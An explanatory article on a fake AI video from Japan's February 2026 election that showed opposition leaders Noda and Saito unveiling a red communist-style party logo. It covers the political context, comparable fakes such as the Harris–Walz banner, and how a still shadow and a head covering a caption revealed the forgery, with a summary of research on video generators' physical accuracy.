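# The fake video of Japanese opposition leaders Noda and Saito with a communist-style logo

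## The election, the new party and the real logo announcement

Before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026, an AI-generated video circulated online that falsely showed two opposition leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, presenting a red, communist-style logo as the emblem of their new party. Noda and Saito had shown reporters a different logo at a real press conference on 16 January, and fact-checkers identified the video as fake from visible errors in the picture. According to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, the Japan Times found fake videos, including this one, and invented news spreading rapidly on social media during the campaign.

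Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a prompt or an example. A deepfake is video, image or sound, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Some writers use the word more loosely. In *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか。日本にも参考になる『判定』の問題*, the journalist Furuta (2026) defines it as any fake made with AI and mentions it alongside the newer term "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI content. The Noda and Saito video is a deepfake in the strict sense because it shows two real politicians in a scene that never took place. An artifact is a visible or audible error left by making or altering a file, such as a hand with six fingers.

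### Why Japan voted in February

Japan's parliament, the Diet, has two chambers. The lower one, the House of Representatives, is more powerful because its choice of prime minister stands if the two chambers vote for different people. Voters fill 289 of its 465 seats in single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the other 176 from party lists in eleven regional blocks. A majority is 233 seats. The prime minister can call a snap election by dissolving the house before its term ends.

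Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the election after three months in office. She had become president of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the postwar period, on 4 October 2025. Komeito, the LDP's coalition partner, left the coalition six days later. Takaichi then partnered with the Japan Innovation Party and won the Diet's vote for prime minister on 21 October, but the two parties held 232 lower house seats on the eve of the election, one short of a majority.

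Takaichi gave her reasons for the early election on 19 January (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae*, 2026). At the previous lower house election, in 2024, the LDP had campaigned as Komeito's partner and under a different leader. Its pledges had not included many of the policies she now wanted to pursue, above all higher public spending. She wanted voters to decide directly whether she should stay prime minister. Her cabinet also had high approval ratings, and observers at the time saw the early date as an attempt to win seats while it was still popular.

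In the same statement she named the alternatives. If her coalition fell short, she told voters, there would be "a Prime Minister Noda, a Prime Minister Saito, or someone else entirely". The two men in the fake video were therefore her main rivals for the office, and any picture of them unveiling a party emblem bore on the central choice of the election. (Saito had already said that Noda would take the post if their party won.)

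News of Takaichi's election plan came out on 13 January. Noda and Saito agreed on their merger on 15 January and announced the new party's name the next day. Takaichi confirmed the election on 19 January and dissolved the house on 23 January. The official campaign, the period in which candidates may legally ask for votes, began on 27 January. The country voted on 8 February, 16 days after the dissolution, the shortest such interval in Japan since the Second World War.

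### Noda, Saito and their parties

Yoshihiko Noda, 68, was a former prime minister and the leader of the Constitutional Democratic Party (CDP), which Yukio Edano had founded in 2017. The CDP was centrist or centre-left, and its colour was blue. With 148 lower house seats, it was the largest opposition party. It opposed nuclear power and had for years considered the 2015 security laws unconstitutional. Those laws let Japan use force when an attack on an ally threatens Japan's own survival.

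Tetsuo Saito, 73, trained as an engineer and worked for a construction company before he entered the Diet in 1993. He later served as environment minister and as land and transport minister in LDP-led governments. From November 2024 he led Komeito, a party with 24 lower house seats that serves as the political wing of Soka Gakkai, a large Buddhist lay movement. Komeito had long called its outlook "middle wayism", after the Buddhist idea of a path between extremes.

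Komeito's votes mattered more than its seats. For 26 years its supporters had voted for LDP candidates in constituencies where Komeito did not stand. Takaichi thanked them in her statement of 19 January, recalling campaigns fought together "in midsummer heat or freezing midwinter winds". Saito had taken Komeito out of the coalition on 10 October 2025 over disagreements with Takaichi's leadership and the LDP's handling of a slush-fund scandal. Going into opposition was already a large change for Komeito, and three months later it joined forces with the party its members had spent years helping to defeat.

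### The merger

The deal of 15 January merged the two parties only in the lower house. According to Komeito (2026), lower house members of both parties would join the new party if they endorsed its principles, while the old parties would keep their separate organisations in the upper house and in local assemblies. Komeito would stop running candidates in single-member constituencies, where former CDP candidates could then hope for Komeito votes. In return, Komeito's politicians would get safer seats through favoured places on the new party's lists in the regional blocks.

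Nippon Television calculated from the 2024 results that the LDP would keep only 60 of its 132 constituencies if the CDP and Komeito votes were combined. It assumed that people who had voted for either party would vote for the new one. Many did not, and the new party lost more than two-thirds of its seats.

Komeito said the new party was meant as a "democratic bulwark" against an LDP it called increasingly hawkish and exclusionist. Noda and Saito also hoped to attract moderates from the LDP. The political scientist Emma Dalton, however, argued that electoral strategy rather than shared ideology had brought the parties together. After commenting on the merger, Takaichi called for an end to "politics that focuses only on elections".

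The parties had to settle their differences on defence and energy to share a programme, and the CDP made most of the concessions. Jiji Press' *New Centrist Party in Japan to Focus on Realistic Policies* (2026) quoted a draft that accepted the use of force in a "survival-threatening situation" as constitutional, which the CDP had disputed. The new party kept the aim of a society that does not depend on nuclear power but dropped unconditional opposition to it. Its best-known promise was to cut the consumption tax on food to zero.

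The merger had nothing to do with communism. The Japanese Communist Party took no part in it. That party went into the election with eight seats and ran 176 candidates under its own name. In its founding platform, published under its Japanese name 中道改革連合 (2026), the new party wrote that radical rhetoric was becoming conspicuous on both the right and the left, and it promised to stand up to extremism. It also rejected any politics that makes people obey for the sake of the state or an ideology.

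The new party formally launched on 22 January, the day before the dissolution. Jiji Press' *New Centrist Party Launched with 165 Lawmakers* (2026) reported that it had 144 members from the CDP and 21 from Komeito, making it the main opposition party, with Noda and Saito as joint leaders. J-CAST ニュース's *沈黙の野田佳彦氏に「愚鈍で無知蒙昧」 中道改革連合の合流断念、落選議員が痛烈批判* (2026) reported that on 31 August the new party and the two old ones, which still existed outside the lower house, dropped their plan to merge fully. The party broke up in September, when its Komeito members returned to Komeito and most of the others formed another party.

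### The press conference of 16 January

Noda and Saito gave the new party its name and its logo on Friday 16 January, at a joint press conference in the National Diet in Tokyo. The fullest description of the scene is in Arab News Japan's *Constitutional Democrats and Komeito Parties join forces to reshape balance of power* (2026). The two leaders presented a panel that carried the logo. Saito read out the name, Chudo Kaikaku Rengo, and its short form, Chudo. In English the party called itself the Centrist Reform Alliance. Noda spoke of reform from the centre and promised to resist the pull of the political extremes. A reporter asked how they expected to win against so popular a prime minister, and Noda answered that recent elections had not shown the LDP itself to be popular. At the end the two men posed for photographs. (Arab News Japan made one slip, giving the party's slogan, "Seikatsusha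 First", roughly "ordinary people first", as its name. The other reports of the day leave no doubt about the real one.)

In the AFP photograph that ran with Xinhua's *Japan's main opposition CDPJ, Komeito announce new centrist party name* (2026), Noda stands on the left and Saito on the right. Saito is also on the right in the photograph Komeito published with its own *New reformed-oriented centrist party to be called Centrist Reform Alliance* (2026).

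Noda told reporters that the party's name stood for "finding solutions through deliberation without leaning to the right or left", according to Jiji Press' *CDP, Komeito Form New Party Named “Centrist Reform Alliance”* (2026). Saito stressed the stability of Japan's economy and peace. "Chudo", the word translated as "centrist", is also the Japanese word for the Buddhist Middle Way, so it had a meaning for Komeito's supporters that the English word does not convey. Saito said it meant building agreement among people of different opinions instead of setting them against each other, and that this was different from taking the midpoint between right and left. The leaders notified the internal affairs minister of the party's formation the same day, so its name was on the official record by that evening.

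Komeito, Jiji Press and Arab News Japan all reported what the leaders said about the name, but none of them described the logo's colours or shape or quoted either man on its design. Comparing the real logo with the fake one therefore requires photographs and footage from the day. The written reports do establish the rest of the original: the date and place, the two men side by side, the panel with the logo and the words that went with it.

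The real logo was also new, having been public for only 23 days by polling day. CDP supporters had known that party's blue for years, but the new party had no such history. *中道惨敗、野田佳彦氏が明かした知られざる舞台裏 4月解散前提に「それなりの人たち」にも声を* (工藤, 2026), a report on the news site J-CAST, covers a talk in November 2026 in which Noda looked back on the defeat. He had been planning for a dissolution in April, and counted the lack of time to prepare among the reasons for the loss. He was speaking of the campaign as a whole, but the haste probably also helped whoever made the fake, since voters who had never seen the real emblem had nothing to compare the red one with.

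## What the fake video showed and what it implied

### The clip

The Japan Times described the fake video of Noda and Saito on 7 February, the day before the vote, and compared its red emblem to Chinese Communist Party imagery. According to Business & Human Rights Centre's *Japan* (2026), the article was more broadly about how easily people can now make realistic fake videos and how readily YouTube and TikTok reward accounts that draw large audiences. The Decoder's account of the article mentioned "two party leaders alongside a communist-style red logo" but did not name them.

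One of the errors that gave the clip away was a head that overlapped the captions, so the clip also had text laid over the picture, as on Japanese television news. Whoever made it probably wanted it to look like part of a broadcast. The press accounts omit the wording of the captions, the clip's length, and whether the two men spoke in it.

The accounts establish only the logo's colour and general style, and do not identify a hammer and sickle. The comparison in the Japan Times easily brings one to mind, because the Chinese Communist Party's emblem is a golden hammer and sickle on red. But a red design with some yellow shape on it might have led a journalist to make the same comparison.

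A second fake of the same two men circulated during the campaign. The Star's *Japan election* (2026) reported on 2 February that an AI-altered version of the party's campaign broadcast, in which Noda and Saito danced together, had gone viral on X. The logo clip imitates the logo announcement instead, and The Star's report mentions no red emblem in the dancing video. Figures for the dancing video therefore don't measure how many people saw the logo clip. The dancing video became better known, and the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC), a non-profit founded in 2022 under Japan's Safer Internet Association and edited by Furuta, put "dancing Chudo" in the title of its explainer on the election's AI fakes.

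### A real announcement with a false logo

Most of what the clip showed had a counterpart in the press conference of 16 January.

| Feature | Press conference | Fake video |
|---|---|---|
| People | Noda and Saito | Noda and Saito |
| Occasion | Unveiling of the new party's logo | Unveiling of the new party's logo |
| Emblem | The party's own logo, on a panel | A red, communist-style emblem |
| Speech | Saito read out the name, and both men explained it | Not reported |

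The maker kept the real people and occasion but replaced the logo, which made the fake hard to detect by the usual means. Someone who doubted the clip and searched for the story would have found many genuine reports that Noda and Saito had unveiled a logo at the Diet, and might have been reassured and looked no further. The written reports did not describe the logo, so reading them would not have revealed that the one in the clip was false.

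Searching for news coverage is a better way to catch fakes that invent a whole event than fakes like the logo clip, which drew on a real event that had been reported. In December 2025, a Facebook video claimed that Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for economic security, had frozen 64,000 Chinese bank accounts, and it cited the newspaper Asahi Shimbun. The JFC looked for any such report and found none, and Onoda called the story a complete hoax. An event of that size would have been widely reported, so the lack of coverage was strong evidence against the video.

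An emblem is also an unusual thing to fake because it is a party's statement about itself. Voters hear rivals call a party extreme at every election and can discount it, but in the clip Noda and Saito themselves seemed to be willingly revealing that the party was communist. The clip implied this with a picture, so it contained no sentence such as "this party is communist" that anyone could quote and refute.

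### Two communist parties

A Japanese viewer could connect a communist emblem with either the Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled China as a one-party state since 1949, or the Japanese Communist Party (JCP), a parliamentary party founded in 1922 and legal since 1945. The JCP competes for seats in the Diet and is independent of Beijing. The two parties broke off relations in 1966, when Mao Zedong pressed the JCP to follow his line, and did not restore them until 1998. In 2020 the JCP removed from its programme a passage that had counted China among the countries moving towards socialism, and it has criticised Beijing over Hong Kong and over Chinese ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The JCP's emblem has red flags, a cogwheel and an ear of rice, but no hammer and sickle.

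The red logo could imply that Noda and Saito's "centrist" party was a front for the Japanese far left, or that it served China. The Japan Times' comparison points to the second accusation. A viewer could believe both, and each half of the new party had a history that seemed to fit one of them.

### The history the message could draw on

The CDP had worked with the JCP for years. Before the lower house election of October 2021, the two parties and some smaller parties agreed on a single candidate in more than 200 of the 289 constituencies, and the JCP promised limited support from outside the cabinet if the CDP came to power. LDP politicians campaigned against the pact and mocked the CDP as the "Constitutional Communist Party". The CDP lost seats and its leader, Edano, resigned. Noda, who became leader in September 2024, ruled out governing with the JCP, though the two parties still avoided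 running against each other in some constituencies at the upper house election of July 2025.

This history supports the statement that the CDP had cooperated with communists at elections, but not the idea that the party Noda founded in January 2026 was communist. The merger with Komeito is evidence against that idea. The JCP had built its cooperation with other opposition parties on a demand to repeal the 2015 security laws, and the new party accepted those laws. Komeito had competed with the JCP for the same city voters since the 1960s and, as the LDP's partner, had campaigned against the 2021 pact. The new party's founding platform put economic growth first among its five policies. It planned to achieve growth through investment in people and higher productivity, with lasting wage rises to follow, and little in that plan resembles a communist programme.

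Komeito's historical ties were with China instead. In 1968 Daisaku Ikeda, the president of Soka Gakkai, called for Japan to open diplomatic relations with Beijing. In 1972 Komeito's chairman, Yoshikatsu Takeiri, met the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai and brought China's terms back to Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka, who established relations that September. Later Komeito leaders kept up the contact. Natsuo Yamaguchi met Xi Jinping in January 2013, during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, and Saito went to Beijing in April 2025. According to Komeito, Saito again stressed the value of dialogue between countries at the real press conference.

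Much of Komeito's contact with China was work for Japanese governments, though a hostile viewer might see it as loyalty to Beijing. Tanaka belonged to the LDP, and Yamaguchi and Saito both carried letters from LDP prime ministers. The new party's foreign policy was based on Japan's alliance with the United States, which the JCP wants to end and Beijing regards with suspicion.

Events in the autumn of 2025 had made any link with China more damaging than usual. On 7 November, Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could become a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, the condition set by the 2015 security laws. She was answering a question from Katsuya Okada, a CDP member and former foreign minister. A week later, China's foreign ministry advised its citizens not to travel to Japan. China also complained to the United Nations. A commentary by RSIS (2025), a Singapore school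 of international studies, described letters in which China invoked Japanese militarism and presented Japan as a threat to peace. It also described disinformation meant to stir up disunity inside Japan. *The party needs an enemy* (Bogusz), an analysis published after the vote, describes the campaign against Takaichi as having escalated for months and her victory as a surprise to China's leaders.

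The quarrel also led to false stories in both countries, and the JFC found that they increased sharply after Takaichi's remarks. On Chinese-language social media, users shared Japanese videos with invented subtitles saying that the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa, were not part of Japan. In Japan, a post claiming that Kyoto hotel prices had collapsed for lack of Chinese tourists received 3.39 million views, although booking prices for the rest of the year were slightly higher than a year earlier. By January, many Japanese users had been seeing false or misleading posts about China for two months.

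Beijing was hostile to Takaichi, so some viewers may have concluded that it wanted her rivals to win. Some of those rivals criticised the same remarks as Beijing. Takeshi Kozu (神津, 2026), a candidate of the new party in Nagano, listed them in his official election bulletin among the "dangerous footsteps" threatening peace, alongside rising defence spending and changes to Japan's non-nuclear principles. But a politician can think a prime minister's words reckless without siding with China, and Kozu's party had just accepted the law those words referred to. None of this is evidence that Beijing directed, paid or even preferred the new party.

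### Denny Tamaki in Okinawa

Japanese politicians had been accused of serving China before, without the use of AI. Denny Tamaki was elected governor of Okinawa in 2018 on a platform opposing the plan to move the US Marine base at Futenma to Henoko, another part of the island. Moriyama (2025), in *An Analysis of Counter-Narratives to Disinformation in the 2018 Okinawa Gubernatorial Election*, studied posts on X that called Tamaki "China's agent". The study also describes a case first reported by the broadcaster NHK, in which an undecided student believed false posts during the 2018 campaign, shared them with friends and learned the truth from a newspaper.

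The study is framed around 2018, but its dated examples are later. The most popular is a post from August 2022, when Tamaki was running for re-election. Its writer warned that voting for anyone but Tamaki's opponent would put people's families and lives in danger. By December 2023 it had 2,576 reposts and 8,097 likes, though the account's posts usually got about a hundred likes. A post from 2020, with far fewer readers, attacked Tamaki and the JCP together. Its writer had noticed young party members calling him "Denny-san", took this as respect for an agent of China, and wanted such people removed. The writer conflated Chinese and Japanese communists, as the red logo encouraged viewers to do.

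Tamaki had real contacts with China too. On a 2023 visit he went to tombs from the Ryukyu Kingdom, the state that ruled Okinawa before Japan annexed it, and a video of him dancing at a banquet there drew angry comments on X. Moriyama concludes that such contacts suggest friendly intentions at most and do not show that China controls him. The same reasoning applies to Komeito's visits to Beijing. Based on the content of the posts, Moriyama also thinks the likely sources were people in Japan who wanted to discredit Tamaki's coalition. That inference cannot be extended to the maker of the logo clip.

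When Okinawa voted for governor again in September 2026, the JFC reported that AI deepfakes were spreading alongside the older kinds of smear.

### Harris, Walz and the swapped banner

The closest match to the logo clip comes from the United States. On 9 August 2024, Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, and her running mate Tim Walz took a selfie with campaign volunteers in Phoenix, Arizona. Behind them hung a hand-painted sign that read "Kamala and The Coach", a reference to Walz's years as a school football coach. Within days, a version was circulating in which the sign belonged to the Revolutionary Communists of America and bore a hammer and sickle.

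Alonso and Lever (2024), in *Image of Harris, Walz with communist symbols is fake*, traced the footage for the news agency AFP. A reverse image search led them to a clip posted on 9 August by Brahm Resnik, a Phoenix television journalist, who confirmed that he had filmed it. AFP photographs and a campaign video from another angle showed the original sign. The forger had replaced a smaller poster about abortion with a picture of Marx, Engels, Lenin, Stalin and Mao, and had added the sculpture of a horse's head. The communist group in the fake is real, but it had endorsed neither Harris nor Donald Trump.

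As in Japan, the forger took a real, widely photographed event and replaced the political sign in it. The attack also built on ordinary campaigning, since Trump had been calling Harris a communist and had posted a fake image of her addressing a communist rally. One TikTok user added the text "When they tell you who they are, believe them". In both videos, the false emblem makes an opponent's accusation look like the victims' own admission. The Japanese version went further because Noda and Saito seemed to adopt the emblem as their party's own, while Harris and Walz were only shown standing in front of another group's banner.

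### Satire or deception

Alonso and Lever traced the American fake to the Dilley Meme Team, whose mark was visible in the clip. The pro-Trump group says its mission is to make America great again "by any memes necessary". People who shared the team's sense of humour would have taken the clip as mockery, but others did not. One Facebook user offered it as proof that the Harris and Walz "agenda is about communism". Nobody has publicly identified the maker of the Japanese logo clip, so its purpose has to be judged from what it showed.

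The video could reasonably be read as satire. It shows a former prime minister and the head of a Buddhist-backed party, both promising moderation, unveiling a communist emblem. In a newspaper cartoon, this would be an ordinary jibe about the CDP's old allies and Komeito's Chinese friends. Japanese users were making many jokes with AI at the time, and the dancing video was probably one of them. Few people would believe that two party leaders aged 68 and 73 had spent their campaign broadcast dancing.

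Jokes can also mislead people unintentionally. After the election, an X user called Troy posted a doctored results table in which he had won Kyoto's first district for the LDP as a Black "hip-hop geek" with 78,098 votes. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, judged the post tongue-in-cheek. The picture then spread to Threads and Reddit, where one user wrote "Japan has fallen", and the fact-checkers found it hard to tell which reactions were serious. In November 2025 the JFC had examined an AI image of a burning warehouse belonging to Temu, a Chinese online shop. The joke was that Temu's goods are so cheap that the fire had caused only 7,000 yen of damage. The post reached 11.23 million views, and some people asked whether the fire was real, even though the picture carried the logo of Grok, the AI tool that had made it.

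An attentive reader of any politics could see something absurd in both of those jokes. The logo clip had much less of this. A communist emblem on a centrist party is absurd only to someone who already believes the party is centrist. To a viewer who thought of the CDP as the "Constitutional Communist Party", it would have looked like confirmation. The captions also made the clip less like satire, since a joke does not need them but they help a forger who wants the scene to pass for news. The Japan News' *Social Media and Disinformation* (2026), published the day before the Japan Times article, observed that quite a few false posts in the same campaign seemed designed to damage particular parties or candidates. Its example was a distorted picture of Takaichi's face, so the government's side was also a target.

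The clip, as viewers saw it, is therefore better read as deception than as satire, although its maker may have meant it as a joke. The original caption could change that judgement. A parody label there would support reading the clip as satire, at least until someone reposted the video without the label.

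## How a still shadow and a misplaced caption exposed it

The two known errors in the logo clip are a shadow that did not move and a head that overlapped the captions. A viewer could notice either one without knowing what the real logo looked like.

The Japan Times was already calling the clip fake on 7 February, so somebody had exposed it before the vote, though it is less clear who. The Decoder's account of the newspaper's article lists no visual errors and names no fact-checker. The JFC published 25 fact-checks and six explainers on the election, according to slides by its editor, Furuta. Other fact-checking groups and large news organisations published another 71 checks. In the June 2026 issue of the election magazine *Voters*, Furuta wrote that 16 of these 96 checks dealt with suspected AI material, compared with one at the upper house election of July 2025. His article does not mention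 the logo clip, which any of several newsrooms could have examined.

The description of the errors is brief, but the shadow was presumably Noda's or Saito's, cast on the backdrop behind him. He must have moved visibly while it stayed in place, because a still shadow is normal behind someone who isn't moving.

### How a still picture becomes a video

Both errors are typical of image-to-video generation, in which AI starts from one still picture and generates the frames that follow. No account names the tool behind the logo clip or confirms that it was made this way, so this is only a likely explanation. Some tools label their output. When a clip of a bear eating bread on a road spread in August 2026, the JFC could point to a notice in it identifying the source as Grok Imagine, the video tool from Elon Musk's xAI. The accounts of the logo clip mention no such notice.

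The user of an image-to-video tool uploads a picture and usually types a short description of the movement, such as "the two men smile and nod". The software compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps its main shapes and colours. It then creates a clip of random noise in the same compressed form. A neural network gradually removes the noise over many passes, each guided by the picture and the description. Finally, a second network turns the numbers back into ordinary frames.

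The first network learned to do this from a very large collection of real videos. Its developers added noise to the videos and trained the network to recover the originals. In the process, it learned which frames tend to go together in real footage, so it can produce a likely continuation of a picture that wasn't in its training data.

Stability AI published one such system, Stable Video Diffusion, in 2023, with a paper explaining how it works. The system attaches a copy of the uploaded still to every frame and produces all 14 or 25 frames of a clip together. This keeps faces and clothes consistent from one frame to the next. Commercial tools can now make longer clips, often with sound, but their developers publish much less about how they work.

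In traditional computer animation, an animator builds a scene with a lamp, a body and a wall, and the program calculates the shadow from their positions and recalculates it if the body moves. An image-to-video generator doesn't need a list of objects. It generates a shadow as a dark patch in the picture, which follows the person only as far as the network has learned that pattern from its training videos. The learned pattern is often good enough, but no rule enforces it in a particular clip.

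These generators also tend to copy too much of the still. Zhao and colleagues found in *Identifying and Solving Conditional Image Leakage in Image-to-Video Diffusion Model* (2024) that in the early passes, when the clip is almost pure noise, the network relies too heavily on the uploaded picture because it is the only clear information. The resulting videos have less movement than they should. A shadow on a wall is especially likely to freeze, since walls in real footage hardly ever move and the shadow looks like part of the wall.

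The maker of the logo clip also had to get the red emblem into the scene. An easy way would have been to take a photograph or television screenshot of the press conference, use an image generator to replace the logo, and then animate the result. If the maker did this, the first frame of the fake should closely match a real picture taken on 16 January, apart from the emblem.

Finding the original picture can settle how a fake was made. Thompson (2026), in *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video Of Democratic Virginia Governor*, found that an AI tool had animated two 2023 portrait photographs of Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger. In the resulting clip, she seemed to promise with a sinister smile that she would never take people's guns. The Republican committee of Loudoun County had posted it on X. Nobody has reported finding an original picture for the logo clip.

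The errors make some other methods less likely. If a forger had changed only the mouth and voice in real footage, or put one person's face on another's body, the shadow would still have followed the person who was filmed. Any captions the broadcaster had added would normally have stayed on top of the picture. Generating the whole scene from a written description could produce both errors, but the maker would have needed a tool that could draw two named politicians recognisably and allowed such requests.

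An older technique could also explain the still shadow and the misplaced caption. If someone cut a man's head out of a screenshot and moved it over the picture, the shadow would stay still and the head would pass over the caption. Such animation usually looks crude, and press accounts describe the clip as AI-made, so an AI generator is the better explanation. But the two errors are stronger evidence that someone fabricated the scene than that they used AI.

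### Why the shadow should have moved

Suppose that a single small lamp is *a* metres in front of a speaker's head and a flat wall is *b* metres behind it. The shadow falls where a straight line from the lamp past the head meets the wall. If the head moves sideways by a distance *d*, parallel to the wall, that line swings round with the lamp as its pivot. The line is *a* metres long where it passes the head and *a* + *b* metres long where it reaches the wall. The two triangles it sweeps out have the same shape, so the shadow moves by

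*d*(*a* + *b*)/*a*.

If a lamp is 4 metres from a person's head and the wall is 1 metre behind the head, a sideways movement of 10 centimetres shifts the shadow by 10 × 5/4 = 12.5 centimetres. The shadow always moves farther than the head because the lamp is farther from the wall than from the head. If the lamp were only 1 metre away, the shadow would move 20 centimetres. Even sunlight, whose rays are practically parallel, would shift the shadow by 10 centimetres.

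The difference is smaller on the screen because the wall is farther from the camera than the head is, which makes the shadow's movement look smaller. If the camera is also 4 metres from the head, the two effects cancel and the shadow moves exactly as far across the picture as the head does. For example, if a head 16 centimetres wide spans 160 pixels and moves 10 centimetres to the side, both the head and its shadow should move about 100 pixels. A fact-checker can measure this by pausing the video twice, without knowing exactly where the lamp was.

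The test needs a clear movement to the side, or up and down. If a speaker leans straight towards the lamp, his shadow grows but its centre stays in place. In the same example, a lean of 10 centimetres would widen the shadow of a 16-centimetre head from 20 centimetres to about 20.5, which few people would notice. Talking and blinking barely change a head's outline.

Large lamps also weaken the test. Television crews often light faces through wide panels of cloth or plastic, which blur the edges of shadows. A lamp of width *w* gives the shadow a blurred edge about *wb*/*a* wide. In the example above, a lamp 10 centimetres across blurs the edge over 2.5 centimetres, and the shadow stays distinct. A panel 1 metre across blurs it over 25 centimetres, which is wider than the shadow itself, and leaves only a faint smudge on the wall with no fully dark centre.

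In a room with several lamps, a head casts several shadows, each paler than a single lamp's would be. With four equally bright lamps, the head blocks only a quarter of the light in each shadow. Each shadow still has to move when the head does, so the test works if a viewer can see one clearly. Photographers' flashes at a press conference also throw hard shadows for an instant, which can make real footage look odd, but they don't produce a shadow that stays still for seconds.

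A still shadow has two possible innocent explanations. It may belong to a panel, a microphone stand or a fold in the curtain rather than to the man, in which case it should stay still. Video compression can also interfere, because it saves data by copying parts of the picture that have hardly changed since the previous frame. A very pale shadow in a poor copy may then lag behind and jump. A fact-checker should look for the sharpest copy available and check that the shadow's outline matches the person supposedly casting it.

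### Why a head should not cover a caption

Television stations normally add captions last, after the camera picture is complete. The equipment combines the two at every point of the frame by a simple formula:

output = *k* × caption + (1 − *k*) × camera picture.

Here *k* is the opacity of the caption, from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid. In a solid letter *k* is 1, so the letter completely hides the camera picture behind it, even when the speaker moves. Many captions also have a see-through band behind the letters. If the band's opacity is 0.6, a head behind it shows through at 40% strength, while the letters stay solid.

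A screenshot of the broadcast stores the text, the faces and the curtain as one flat picture, with no record that the text was on top. If the maker of the logo clip animated such a screenshot, the generator had to redraw the captions and the two men together. Its training videos would have included many people walking in front of shop signs, posters and placards, so a head in front of writing would be a likely output. Japanese news programmes often keep a headline in an upper corner, near the height of a speaker's head, so a small movement could make them overlap.

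Redrawing can also damage the letters. Full Fact's *Video shared with claims it shows a large ‘pro-Palestine’ demo in Japan*, about an AI video of vast crowds in a Japanese city, cites an expert who called scrambled text on signs a common artifact of such videos. The strokes of a caption in a generated clip may thicken, merge or waver, whereas a real caption keeps the same shape while it is on screen, apart from slight compression noise. Japanese is hard to generate correctly because many characters have more than ten strokes, and losing one can turn a character into a different one or into nonsense. A forger can avoid these errors by generating the video without text and adding the captions afterwards in ordinary editing software, but the maker of the logo clip apparently didn't.

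People can appear in front of text in genuine broadcasts. A newsreader may stand before a studio screen, and a politician before a printed backdrop or a panel like the one used on 16 January. Camera movement usually distinguishes this text from a caption, because text on a wall or screen shifts in the picture when the camera turns, while a caption stays in the same place. Some editing programs also let users place a title behind a person, an effect popular in online videos. Someone filming a television with a phone may also catch another viewer's head in front of the screen.

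None of these exceptions fits an ordinary news report of a press conference very well, so a head that covers the station's caption is good evidence that the clip is not an untouched broadcast recording. It is weaker evidence of how someone altered the clip, because a caption placed behind a person in an editing program looks much the same in a single frame.

### Frozen boats and fireworks

In August 2026 the JFC examined a nine-second clip with an error very like the still shadow. It appeared to show fireworks in the shape of Chiikawa, a popular cartoon character, above water with boats and spectators. From about the third second, the sparks outlining the character hung motionless without burning out, while new fireworks rose from below. The people and boats never moved. The JFC described this as common in AI videos made from a still image. It also noted that the sound did not match the picture,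 and detection software rated the clip as probably AI-made.

The fireworks are the clearer case, because real sparks fall and fade within seconds whatever the lighting. People on a dark shore might stand nearly still for nine seconds, but boats on water would rock at least slightly. In both clips, the part viewers were meant to watch moved convincingly enough, but something near it did not. This similarity supports the idea that the logo clip also began as a still picture, but cannot prove it.

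By 27 August, the fireworks clip had more than 2.25 million views and over 7,000 reposts on X, despite errors that are obvious once someone points them out. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale et al., 2019) describes seven experiments in which volunteers judged whether scenes had been manipulated. Volunteers spotted larger errors more easily but did poorly overall. The researchers suggested that people rarely need to check shadows in daily life and so never learn to do it automatically. They also found early signs that people could learn to spot such errors. The experiments used still images, whereas video adds movement as a clue but gives viewers less time to look at each frame.

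### What researchers have measured

Research on AI video explains why a clip can look realistic and still get a shadow wrong. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 short scenes of physical events, such as falling objects and mixing liquids. They filmed each scene twice from three angles, which gave 396 videos. They then gave video generators the beginning of a scene, either a single frame or a few seconds, and compared the next five seconds they generated with the real footage.

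Two real recordings of the same event are never identical, so the researchers set the similarity between their own repeated takes as 100%. The most physically accurate generator, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5% when it received several seconds of video. OpenAI's Sora, which received a single frame, scored about 10%, among the lowest results. The team also showed pairs of real and generated videos to a Google AI model and asked it to pick out the generated one. Sora's videos looked the most realistic by this test, with the model picking correctly only 55.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

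This comparison is somewhat harsh on the generators. A single frame often leaves open what happens next, such as whether a speaker leans left or right, so a generator can lose marks for a continuation that is physically possible but different from the real one. The still shadow is a more serious error because it is inconsistent with the rest of the clip, whichever way the man moved.

Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in *VideoPhy-2* (2025) by asking people to judge the videos. They gave video generators written descriptions of 200 kinds of action, many involving sport or objects, and the judges rated whether each video followed its description and obeyed everyday physics. On the hardest descriptions, the best generator managed both in only 22% of cases. The worst failures involved the conservation of mass and momentum, such as objects that grew, vanished or sped up for no reason.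 The error rate for a fake press conference is probably far lower, because two men standing behind a panel are much easier to generate than a gymnast or a juggler, and a forger can make a clip several times and keep the best version.

Such errors may occur because generators imitate training examples instead of learning general laws. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2025) tested this with simple simulated videos of moving and colliding shapes. The models predicted the motion almost perfectly when speeds and sizes resembled those in training. They failed outside that range, and using larger models and more data did not solve the problem. The models seemed to rely on the most similar training example, matching it by colour first, then by size, speed and shape. If commercial generators work similarly, they should render shadows well in common scenes but less reliably in unusual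 ones. However, the experiment used small models and artificial videos, so this is a guess about the products that forgers use.

Generators have improved since those tests, which covered systems from 2024 and early 2025. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it said that earlier systems might make a missed basketball shot jump into the hoop, whereas Sora 2 let the ball bounce off the backboard. In June 2026, Furuta wrote that the blurred faces and unnatural mouths that used to make fakes easy to recognise had largely gone, and that in many new fakes the lighting, blinking and small changes in voice were indistinguishable from real ones. While watching supposed footage of air strikes on Iran, Furuta had concluded that people could no longer tell real from fake by eye.

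The fireworks check two months later seems to contradict this, but the JFC found that the clip was a reposted older AI video, so it may be weak evidence of what tools could do in August 2026. Old fakes and cheap tools remain in use, so physical errors will keep turning up even if the best generators stop making them.

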